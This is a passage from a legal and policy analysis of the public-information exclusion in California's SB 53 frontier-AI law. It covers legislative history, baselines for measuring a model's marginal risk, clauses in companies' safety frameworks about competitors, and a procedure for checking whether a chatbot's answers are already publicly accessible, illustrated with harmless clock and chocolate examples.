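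In 2025, New York's Legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, which included a "probable consequence" test. The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. The new definition of catastrophic risk has no such test and follows SB 53's definition, including the exclusion for information available "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

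A developer can therefore make one judgement about public information for both states, but a mistake may cost more in New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the New York Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027.

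The New York law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules. Any guidance the office issues on the exclusion may be the first official interpretation of the wording the two laws share. A California court could find such guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it. New York's decision to copy the clause in 2026 is not evidence of what California's legislators meant by it in 2025.

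### How much weight a court would give this history

California courts start with the words of a statute and turn to its legislative history mainly when those words are ambiguous. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially similar form," and the phrase can reasonably be read in more than one way, so a court would probably look at the history. Committee and floor analyses of SB 53 itself are the best evidence, because legislators had them when they voted. A trade group's letter is weaker evidence of what the Legislature intended, because it shows what the group wanted, but a request that legislators saw and only partly granted can help explain the compromise.

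Courts generally give little weight to bills that never became law, since a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the words in dispute. SB 1047 is better evidence than most failed bills because both houses passed it, the quoted parts of the veto message do not criticise the exclusion, and the same senator returned the next year with a bill that came to include a similar clause. A court could reasonably use SB 1047's history to learn what problem the drafters were trying to solve. For example, the committee's June 2024 remark about online information that came from another AI helps explain why later versions restricted AI sources.

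That history is much weaker evidence that the change in wording changed the meaning. In *People v. Trevino*, the Supreme Court of California inferred a difference in meaning from different wording in enacted provisions, but SB 1047 was never enacted. The two bills also had different purposes. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Legislators might want different exceptions for a prohibition and a reporting duty.

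The omission of the "ordinary person" from SB 53 matters most. A developer could argue that the Legislature protected people without specialist skills in SB 1047 and chose not to in SB 53, so a journal that only specialists understand is as good a public source as a beginner's manual. The state could reply that "substantially similar form" replaced the ordinary person and serves much of the same purpose, because an article for specialists and instructions for beginners differ in form.

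The state's reply is slightly better because it gives the new words a purpose and fits the committee's explanation that a frontier model can synthesize information that a search engine would only point someone to. The developer's argument relies on a later bill's omission of a phrase from an earlier bill that never took effect. An evaluator should therefore still record whether only specialists can use a public source, and treat this as evidence about the source's form.

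## Choosing a baseline: the arguments and what companies do

Several AI companies use baselines in their safety frameworks that SB 53's public-information exclusion does not allow. The choice of baseline can determine the result, because a model may greatly help people who otherwise have only a library but add almost nothing for people who already have a competitor's chatbot.

Suppose 100 beginners try to restart the tower clock with a new chatbot, and 40 succeed. All the figures in this table are invented.

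| Baseline | Successes per 100 at the baseline | Difference with the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: beginners with a library and a search engine | 10 | +30 |
| Beginners with the tools of 2021 | 12 | +28 |
| Beginners with the company's last chatbot | 30 | +10 |
| Beginners with a competitor's chatbot | 38 | +2 |
| Clockmakers working alone | 90 | −50 |

A developer who wants to report a small contribution can compare its model with a competitor's chatbot, and a critic can compare the same model with a library, without either making an arithmetic error.

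### The case for measuring what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. They were writing about open-weight models, and by marginal risk they meant the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already create. An evaluator can apply most of the method to a closed model too. For the tower clock, the steps would be:

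1. **Identify the threat.** Describe the misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they have. A beginner with a toolbox and a free weekend is a different threat from a firm of clockmakers.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Find out how often people restart the clock without the model.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The tower may have a locked door and a caretaker who visits every evening.
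4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** A chatbot that repeats the library's manual may only duplicate an existing risk. A chatbot that brings forty people to the tower in one night may overwhelm a caretaker who can handle two.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** The town might change the lock, or the caretaker might use the same chatbot to recognise tampering.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment may assume, for example, that chatbots will not improve much before the lock is changed.

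Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two real cases. The risk from software that automatically finds security flaws looked low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders had better access to their own systems. The risk was considerable for altered sexual images of people who had not consented. Photoshop had long made these images possible, but open models allowed far more people to produce them of a specific person, because they required no special skills.

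Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the incomplete studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong. For example, a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues found that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but it did not establish how much risk already existed, and such information was also on the internet. A developer should not treat a gap in the evidence for marginal risk as showing that the risk is low.

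The main argument of principle is that a developer should be responsible only for what its model adds. In the table, ten beginners would have restarted the clock with the library alone. Restricting the chatbot would not stop them, and it would inconvenience everyone who wanted to learn about clocks for ordinary reasons. A developer also has no control over what the library lends.

There is also a practical argument for measuring marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and the evidence is thin. An evaluator may be able to show that a model makes a task easier without knowing how likely a catastrophe was to begin with. The brief supports measuring marginal risk in general but criticizes companies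 that measure it against their competitors.

### How a baseline can hide risk

A reader can't tell from the word "marginal" what a model is being compared with. Two companies could both report a small marginal risk when one had compared its model with a search engine and the other with a competitor's release from last month. A reader could not use those reports to rank the two models. Companies can easily fix this by stating the baseline every time.

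A moving baseline is harder to deal with. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the release before it. If the risk starts at 100, five releases at that limit take it to 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 and 161.1. The risk is then about 61% above the start, although each release raised it by only 10%. The eighth release would more than double the original risk. If the company had instead compared every release with the original 100 and kept the same 10% limit, it would have rejected the second.

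Williams and colleagues describe a similar "boiling frog" effect across an industry. Each company judges, perhaps correctly, that its contribution is small, and nobody adds up the contributions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

A company can limit the drift without giving up comparison. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The point of comparison stays fixed until Anthropic publishes another analysis, so several small improvements can together trigger one. This limits the drift only if "significantly" keeps the same meaning from one release to the next.

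Findings of low marginal risk also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The comparison needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the 2024 judgement about open models today, although the announcement does not refute that judgement.

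Finally, the total risk can be large even when the marginal risk is small. The new chatbot in the table adds only two successes to the competitor's 38, but 40 in 100 beginners can now restart the clock. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Any company that reports a marginal figure could do the same.

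### Five candidate baselines

A baseline of no AI captures everything that AI has contributed and does not change when another company releases a model, but it cannot separate one developer's contribution from another's. If five companies have chatbots equally good at clock repair, each will appear to add 30 successes, even if withdrawing any one of them would make little difference. The baseline also becomes harder to observe as more people use AI for everyday research.

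Using the tools of a fixed past year as the baseline gives a similar result and keeps the baseline from drifting. But the cutoff can exclude ordinary public sources as well as AI. If a clockmaker published a beginner's guide in 2025, a chatbot that repeats it may add a great deal compared with the tools of 2021 while adding nothing to today's public sources. The choice of year also matters. GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, came out in 2020 and the much stronger GPT-4 in 2023, so a 2023 baseline includes abilities that would count as new against a 2021 baseline.

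The company's last model is the easiest comparison, because the company has full access to it and can repeat the same tests. It is a reasonable baseline for deciding how much new testing a release needs. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not normally require extra safety measures for a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Distilling means training a model on another model's outputs.) But using this baseline to decide whether a release is acceptable allows the drift described above. It can also carry forward an old mistake, since a company that underestimated its first model may approve each successor for being only slightly better.

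Using a competitor's model as the baseline is realistic because a person seeking help with a weapon today can use any model on the market. A baseline that omits those models overstates what the new chatbot changes. But a company usually knows little about its competitor's model, and the standard becomes more lenient whenever a careless competitor releases a model.

Comparing a chatbot's users with human experts shows how good the help is, or how well the users perform, but not how beginners would do without the chatbot. In the table, the chatbot's users had 50 fewer successes than the expert clockmakers, but four times as many beginners succeeded with the chatbot as with the library alone. A company that tested only whether its model matched an expert could miss that increase.

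### What companies' frameworks use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI publishes a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53, and also uses it for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and its current text took effect on 8 July 2026. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, the table gives the 2025 wording that Williams and colleagues quote.

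| Company and document | Threshold or clause | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 53 framework, Tier 1 | Minimal advantage, minor uplift, or lower barriers for experts | Public information or search engines, for "minimal advantage" |
| OpenAI, SB 53 framework, Tier 2 | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, SB 53 framework, Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process for a biological threat without human intervention | None stated |
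| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" thresholds, matching Tiers 2 and 3 | Tools of 2021 for High; none stated for Critical |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026, new weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
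| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Clause on how securely to protect a model, not a CBRN threshold | Publicly available models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model" | Everything else, apparently including other models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Material uplift in CBRN weapons | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
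| Microsoft, February 2025 | Marginal uplift, as part of a wider risk assessment | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |

xAI had also published a framework by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues do not list it among those that refer to competitors' models. An evaluator should always look up the version in force when a model came out. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the one of 26 May revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

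OpenAI's 2021 baseline may change as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra on 1 September. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, reports on the same three categories as the April 2025 text: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

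In the *Preparedness Framework*, the 2021 baseline affects which types of risk OpenAI closely tracks, as well as how dangerous it considers a particular model. OpenAI closely tracks a type of risk only if, among other conditions, the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.

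Tier 1 resembles SB 53's public-information exclusion but covers more. Its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, and a model that gives minor uplift can also fall into this tier. Public sources may not contain that help in a substantially similar form, so a Tier 1 rating does not show that the exclusion applies, though it may support an argument that the help is below expert level.

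Tier 2 combines a fixed year, a human expert and the internet as baselines. Its threshold refers to the tools of 2021, but the example beside it describes information that resembles direct contact with a subject-matter expert and would be hard for a non-specialist to get from manuals or the open internet, with no date given for the internet. These baselines usually lead to the same judgment. They differ for the 2025 beginner's guide, which makes the information easy to find today but was not among the tools of 2021.

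SB 53 also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's Tier 2 does not mention. OpenAI's SB 53 framework leaves these for further research and work with national security officials, partly because much nuclear weapons expertise is classified. The *Preparedness Framework* describes the concern as a model that could "meaningfully counterfactually enable" a radiological threat, which is a comparative standard, but it does not state the baseline for the comparison.

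Anthropic's policy is an uncertain guide to its judgements under SB 53. In the policy, "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers CBRN threats, according to its announcement. An evaluator should take the baseline for SB 53 from that framework and not assume that it is the AI of 2023.

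Meta applies a but-for test to a single model, which makes its test the most favourable to a developer. If two companies release equally capable chatbots, and either would be enough for a beginner to succeed, neither meets the threshold, because the beginner could have used the other.

### Clauses about competitors' safeguards

A company can also use a competitor as the baseline when it decides how strongly to protect a model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. A company using this baseline could relax its own safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

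OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It applies if another developer releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

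The argument for such clauses is that if anyone can use an unguarded chatbot instead, a second company's expensive safeguards may achieve little, and their cost may put that company at a disadvantage. Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument. It says that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

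Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely establish the facts it needs. It must know that the competitor's model has passed a dangerous threshold, which is hard to determine even for its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it was still determining whether the model had reached the level that required them. The company must also know how good the competitor's safeguards are, but developers may keep some safeguards secret, and others do not show in a model's behaviour. The company also has a commercial interest in reaching a convenient answer.

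Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if people who intend harm know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. To see why the first condition matters, suppose 100 beginners want to restart the clock. The library gives each a 10% chance of success, and an unguarded chatbot gives each a 40% chance, but only 50 of them know that a competitor offers an unguarded chatbot. While the famous company keeps its safeguards, about 25 succeed, 20 who know about the competitor's chatbot and 5 who don't. If the company removes its safeguards because the competitor's model is just as capable, all 100 can use its chatbot and about 40 succeed.

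Combining models can raise the total further, because one may be better at diagnosing the fault and another at planning the repair. Accidents follow yet another pattern. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it, regardless of what a competitor's chatbot does.

The brief's broader objection is that the least responsible company ends up setting the standard for everyone. European transport regulation also uses a comparative test, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause takes effect when another company has done worse. Williams and colleagues observe that a regulator would hardly let an airline reduce its safety measures because another airline had caused more deaths. They find some precedent in biological research, where one more laboratory working on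 a virus that others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight.

These objections are a good reason not to act on such a clause without strong evidence, but a weaker reason not to have one, because a company may one day face a competitor whose model is equally capable, well known and unprotected. OpenAI's conditions address some of the objections, especially the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor. But that requirement is relative to one other company and does not limit total risk, so several companies could each stay slightly more protective than the worst one while all becoming less safe.

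The *Preparedness Framework* also lists the baseline risk from other companies' deployments among the factors OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It does not attach the clause's conditions, such as a public acknowledgement, to this factor. Someone checking an OpenAI decision should therefore look for the influence of competitors' models even if the company has not announced that it is using the clause.

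Anthropic's approach has changed several times. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government. In October 2024 it added a broader clause under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this clause with a division between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers and what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. Anthropic says its previous policy took no account of whether other developers acted similarly, but this overlooks the 2024 clause.

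Anthropic's current commitments about competitors mostly push it towards more protection. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them. But it may still justify going ahead partly by citing the risk that other developers create anyway. If it does so while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These rules help outsiders see when a competitor has influenced a decision, but they do not cap the resulting risk.

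Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction in 2025. The February version of its framework said that the company's adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that line but kept the clause about weaker security at other companies.

### Which baselines fit SB 53

Of the five baselines, the one without AI comes closest to what the public-information exclusion requires, but it needs two corrections. It must leave out private sources, such as a clockmaker's advice. The Act disqualifies foundation models but not other AI, so the baseline can include, for example, a narrow program that only identifies clock parts from photographs. Even with these corrections, showing that beginners do equally well with the public source is not enough, because the source must also present the information in a form substantially similar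 to the model's output.

A baseline of 2021 tools only partly fits the exclusion, which covers information that "is" publicly accessible. That wording suggests that a source published last month can count. A developer with test results measured against a 2021 baseline should therefore check whether newer public sources, such as the 2025 beginner's guide, account for some of the model's apparent contribution. It should also check whether the 2021 tools included an early foundation model. The California Report's baseline of "prior technologies" would need the same checks.

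SB 53's baseline excludes foundation models, which normally rules out the company's last model and competitors' models. A developer therefore cannot excuse a new model by pointing to the previous one's answers, which prevents the simplest kind of drift. The baseline can still move when people publish new books, articles and websites. It is harder to say whether published text written by AI can count toward it.

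A competitor's model may still matter under the "materially contribute" standard if the developer has evidence that the attacker knew about the model, could have switched to it, and would have done as well with it alone.

Comparing a chatbot with a human expert can help show whether its assistance is "expert-level", but not whether the information it provides is already public.

A competitor clause does not change these answers, because it concerns a company's safeguards, not the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer that relaxed its safeguards would still have to comply with its published SB 53 framework. OpenAI's SB 53 framework has no competitor clause and commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Using the clause in the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore not excuse a breach of that commitment.

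## Deciding whether information is already publicly accessible

SB 53 does not define "publicly accessible", so an evaluator has to decide which sources count before searching them for the information. That decision depends on who must be able to reach a source and how much effort it can take them.

A harmless example can stand in for weapons information. A worker at a chocolate factory asks a chatbot why the bars are coming out dull, and the chatbot explains how to temper the chocolate, which means cooling and rewarming it so that it sets with a shine. If a popular baking site has the explanation, it is clearly public. If the explanation appears only in a student's thesis on a shelf in one university library, the public can still reach it, but only people who learn that the thesis exists and travel to read it.

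### Accessible to whom, and with how much effort

The exclusion in the final SB 1047 used "reasonably" to limit how much effort accessing the information could take, and "ordinary person" to identify who had to be able to access it. SB 53 has neither term, and the omission of "reasonably" may matter as much as the omission of "ordinary person".

The skill needed to follow a source is best treated as evidence about its form, as with the clock journals. The effort needed to find a source is a separate matter. A developer would have a weak argument that any source now open to the public counts, however long it takes to find. In ordinary speech, "accessible" often means easy to reach, and without a limit on effort the exclusion would cover any document in any unlocked room. A court that construes the Act liberally, as the Act requires, is unlikely to read an exception that broadly.

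Other texts do little to clarify the clause. A California Legislature analysis paraphrased it as referring to "a publicly available source", so legislators probably attached no special meaning to the word "accessible". Federal export-control rules define published information in some detail, but SB 53 does not adopt their definition.

An evaluator should record whether any member of the public can get each source, and how long someone who doesn't already know the information would need to find it. The first usually has a yes-or-no answer. SB 53 sets no cut-off for search time, so an evaluator who writes only "public" has applied their own without disclosing it.

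### Practical obscurity

Federal courts faced a similar problem in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's "rap sheet," a list of his arrests, charges and convictions. A state commission had linked his family's company to organized crime. The requesters wanted only the entries that were already matters of public record, and they sued in 1979. According to the Reporters Committee, two of Medico's brothers died while the case continued, and the FBI released their files. The bureau still refused to release his.

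The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, but it exempts law-enforcement records whose release could be expected to cause an unjustified invasion of personal privacy. The requesters argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in events that were already public. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The separate records were public but had a "practical obscurity", a phrase the Court took from the government's argument. The Court also reasoned that the government would not have spent money compiling the entries if they had been "freely available".

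The lower court had wanted a trial judge to determine whether the information was publicly available at its source, though a dissenting judge on that court doubted that this was feasible. The Supreme Court avoided the problem by protecting the rap sheets of private citizens as a category. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, which explained the ruling to federal agencies, quoted the Court's view that the interest in keeping such information obscure "will always be high". An agency therefore need not investigate how hard each entry is to find. SB 53 has no such rule, so its evaluators have to investigate availability case by case.

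The ruling supports the point that information can be on the public record and still be hard to reach, and that a court may treat the difference as important. It does not settle what SB 53 means. The Court was interpreting "personal privacy", which it tied to people's control over information about themselves, and general technical facts do not raise that interest. It also relied on the fact that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, and it conceded that in many contexts the difficulty of obtaining information is no reason to exempt it from a disclosure law. In 1989, searching for scattered records meant visiting buildings, whereas people can now do much of that work with a search engine. The decision is a good reason to record how hard a source is to find, but it is poor authority for any particular cut-off.

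### Doubtful sources

The Court quoted a dictionary that defines private information as restricted to "a particular person or group or class of persons". Reversing that definition gives a workable test of "publicly". A source qualifies if anyone willing to take the necessary steps can use it, but not if a gatekeeper admits only certain people.

Free web pages normally count as publicly accessible, although a page that no search engine lists may be too hard to find to qualify. Textbooks also qualify. Their price counts against them, but the Act uses the word "accessible", not "free", and libraries lend them. A manual that its publisher sells only to licensed professionals would not qualify.

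The same reasoning covers most paywalled journals. If anyone with a bank card can buy an article, payment is only a step in getting it. The record of effort should still include the cost, because one article at $40 is a small obstacle but fifty would cost $2,000. But some databases sell access only to institutions, and a person without a university post may be unable to use them unless a library offers access to visitors.

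A thesis that exists only in a library is the closest modern equivalent of the courthouse file. If the library admits visitors or sends scans to anyone who asks, the thesis is open to the public. But if the catalogue lists only the title, a searcher is unlikely to know what the thesis contains, and a developer with no other source has a weak case that the information was already publicly accessible. The developer may know about the thesis only because a scan was in its training data, and the developer's access to the text doesn't show that the public can get it.

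The argument for treating foreign-language papers as publicly accessible is that the public includes people who read Korean or German. The argument against is that most people in California would need a translation, and the tool they use may itself be a foundation model, which the Act does not accept as a source. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) suggests that an evaluator also should not assume a fluent reader would find a foreign source quickly. In one test, four native Korean speakers tried to answer questions about Korean web pages using search engines but no AI. With 30 minutes per question, they solved 9 out of 60 and ran out of time on 44. The questions were deliberately hard, and many concerned entertainment and places, so the result is weak evidence about technical papers.

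It is harder to decide whether leaked documents count as publicly accessible. The Act has no explicit requirement that publication be lawful, and once hundreds of sites have copied a document, anyone can read it. But the US government treats classified information as still classified after a leak, a searcher who downloads it may face legal trouble, and counting it as public would let a developer benefit from someone else's theft. A developer would be unwise to rely on a leak as its only source, and its lawyers should decide what to do before a searcher opens the document.

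Whether a withdrawn page is still publicly accessible depends largely on whether copies survive. If a public web archive has one, people can still read it. If no copy survives, the exclusion does not apply, because it covers only information that is public now. In a case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 noticeboards, the Supreme Court recognised that releasing them later could still harm a former cadet's privacy, because people who saw them at the time might have forgotten them. Similarly, a chatbot could restore a page that its publisher had removed for safety.

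Some sites open only with special software, but this is a small barrier because the software is often free and ordinary sites also need a browser. A stronger objection to calling these sites publicly accessible is that ordinary search engines don't list them and their addresses may circulate privately. A site still counts as publicly accessible if a public directory gives its address and anyone can enter, though the record should note the extra effort needed to reach it. A forum doesn't count if it admits only people whom existing members vouch for.

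### Internet access is not the same as having the answer

Researchers have built several question sets meant to be hard to answer with a web search. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The answers in BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp are obscure but checkable facts, and LiveBrowseComp's answers depend on facts that were no more than 90 days old when its questions were written.

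| Question set | Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% |
| GPQA | PhD-level experts | 65% |
| VCT | Novices with the internet but no AI | 5.1% |
| VCT | Experts with 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI | 22.2% |
| HPCT | Novices with the internet but no AI | 10.4% |
| HPCT | Experts with 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI | 31.0% |
| BrowseComp | People with web search only, for at least two hours before giving up | 30% |
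| LiveBrowseComp | The same group, under the same conditions | 31% |

The GPQA figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which also gives 96.3% for the best AI model. GPQA questions are multiple-choice with four options, so the non-experts did only nine percentage points better than guessing, although they spent over 35 minutes per question on average. Artificial Analysis reports the human scores for the "Diamond" subset of 198 questions, but the experts' 65% is for the whole collection before filtering. Experts largely agreed on the Diamond questions, so 65% understates their accuracy on that subset.

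The VCT and HPCT figures come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question presents four to ten statements, and a person must pick out every correct one. Someone guessing at four statements would get them all right about one time in sixteen, so the novices' 5.1% on the VCT may be close to chance. Novices who also had AI models scored 27.7%, more than the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar expert score, 21.1%, on the text-only questions. The models' own scores on the VCT rose from about 30% in 2024 to about 52% in 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

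*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence for SB 53. Its question writers documented the public web pages that led to each answer, but other people failed to find about seven in ten of the answers, even though they had to search for two hours before giving up. Every answer would count as accessible if being on an open web page were enough, but most would not if the standard also considered the effort needed to find them.

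In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key published paper. Novices without AI scored 58.2% and novices with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that providing the paper turned a search task into a reading task. If so, AI may help with such tasks largely by finding the right source. The evidence is tentative because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

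None of these scores shows that the information was not public. A novice may open the right page without recognising the answer, and many of the questions require judgement as well as facts. The writers also chose questions for their difficulty, so the scores do not measure what share of a chatbot's ordinary answers people could find for themselves. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's writers checked that up to five simple searches would not reveal an answer, and revised any question that another person could solve within ten minutes. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that the test does not measure the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. The randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that high scores on such tests may overstate how much AI helps novices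 in a physical laboratory.

### A procedure for checking an output

Finding out whether a particular answer is public requires searching for it. The chocolate factory can illustrate how to organise the search.

The evaluator first splits the chatbot's answer into separate claims. The order of the steps should be one of these claims, because the evaluator would otherwise miss what the chatbot added by arranging the facts. The evaluator separately judges whether the public pieces together provide the information in a substantially similar form.

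Before anyone searches, the evaluator writes down which kinds of source count and how long each person has to search. Without these limits, people could get the answer they want by searching longer or stopping early. Existing question sets have no agreed time limit. BrowseComp's check used ten minutes, while *LiveBrowseComp* dropped any question that one of three people solved within thirty. A sensible compromise is to report what searchers found within half an hour and within two hours.

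The searchers must not see the chatbot's answer. Someone who has read it can type a phrase from it into a search engine and immediately find a matching page. This proves that the page exists, but not that a person without the chatbot would have found it. AI search tools have a similar weakness. *LiveBrowseComp* found that they answered up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions with search turned off. When they could search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses instead of from pages they had found. An evaluator can use such a tool to look for more sources after the human search ends, but should log those sources separately.

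Search engines now include AI summaries, which people in a no-AI group have to avoid. Zhang and colleagues had their no-AI group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries, and tracked every use of the AI models on the study's own platform. They also paid most of the people doing the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, to reduce the temptation to cheat.

A question can give away part of the answer too. A searcher who is asked "How fast should the belt in the cooling tunnel run?" learns that belt speed matters. The evaluator can measure this effect by giving one group of searchers only the worker's original question and another group a pointed question about each claim.

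Each searcher logs the search terms, the pages opened, the date and time, and any payment, registration or translation required, and saves a copy of each useful page. The dates are essential because, as *K-BrowseComp* notes, web pages and search rankings change. Two specialists then compare each saved page with the chatbot's claim, without seeing each other's grades. Specialists do this because a layperson might accept, for example, a page about milk chocolate as support for a claim about dark chocolate.

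Suppose there are six searchers in each group, with two hours each, and the specialists confirm the matches below. All the figures are invented.

| Claim in the chatbot's answer | Found from the worker's question | Found from a pointed question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the melted chocolate, then warm it slightly before moulding | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Free web pages |
| The right temperatures for this type of chocolate | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Textbook and free web pages |
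| The right belt speed for this cooling tunnel | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Manufacturer's manual, after free registration |
| The order in which to change the settings | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | German trade journal, $40 an article |
| The cooling tunnel caused the streaks in the worker's photograph | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | None |

The first two claims are plainly public, so the evaluator only has to judge their form. The belt speed is also public, because anyone can register for the manual and most people who looked for the figure found it. The exclusion covers "information", so the result from the pointed questions fits its wording better. But nobody in the other group thought to look up the belt speed. The chatbot helped by identifying what to look for, and the evaluator should consider whether that counts as assistance beyond the information in the manual.

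The order of the settings depends on one searcher who could read German and was willing to pay. A developer can argue that the journal is public, but should expect a challenge if it relies on the journal alone. The exclusion does not cover the claim about the worker's own photograph, because no public source could explain that photograph.

A failed search is weak evidence when few people searched. Even if 39% of people could find a source, six searchers would all miss it about 5% of the time. Thirty searchers would all miss it equally often if about 10% of people could find it. A single find proves that a source exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

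### Keeping the search log secure

The log is harmless for chocolate, but a log that matches every claim about a weapon to its best public source could do more damage than the chatbot's answer, because it would make obscure sources easy to find. The evaluator should keep the claims and the sources in separate files, linked only by code numbers, and restrict who can open both. Each searcher should see only some of the questions. Search engine companies also receive the search terms, so security staff should approve sensitive terms in advance.

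In the AGORA text of the Act, the Office of Emergency Services must let only staff with "a specific need to know" see reports about internal use of models, and the assessments that developers send it are exempt from California's public records law. A company can restrict its own log in the same way and publish only the number of claims, the kinds of source and the search limits.

A developer may redact details from the documents the Act requires it to publish if this is necessary to protect public safety or national security, among other reasons. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The requirement to keep information may not cover a log that was never part of a published document. But the log is the main evidence for the published conclusion, so a careful developer would keep it for at least five years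 too.

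## What export control law treats as public

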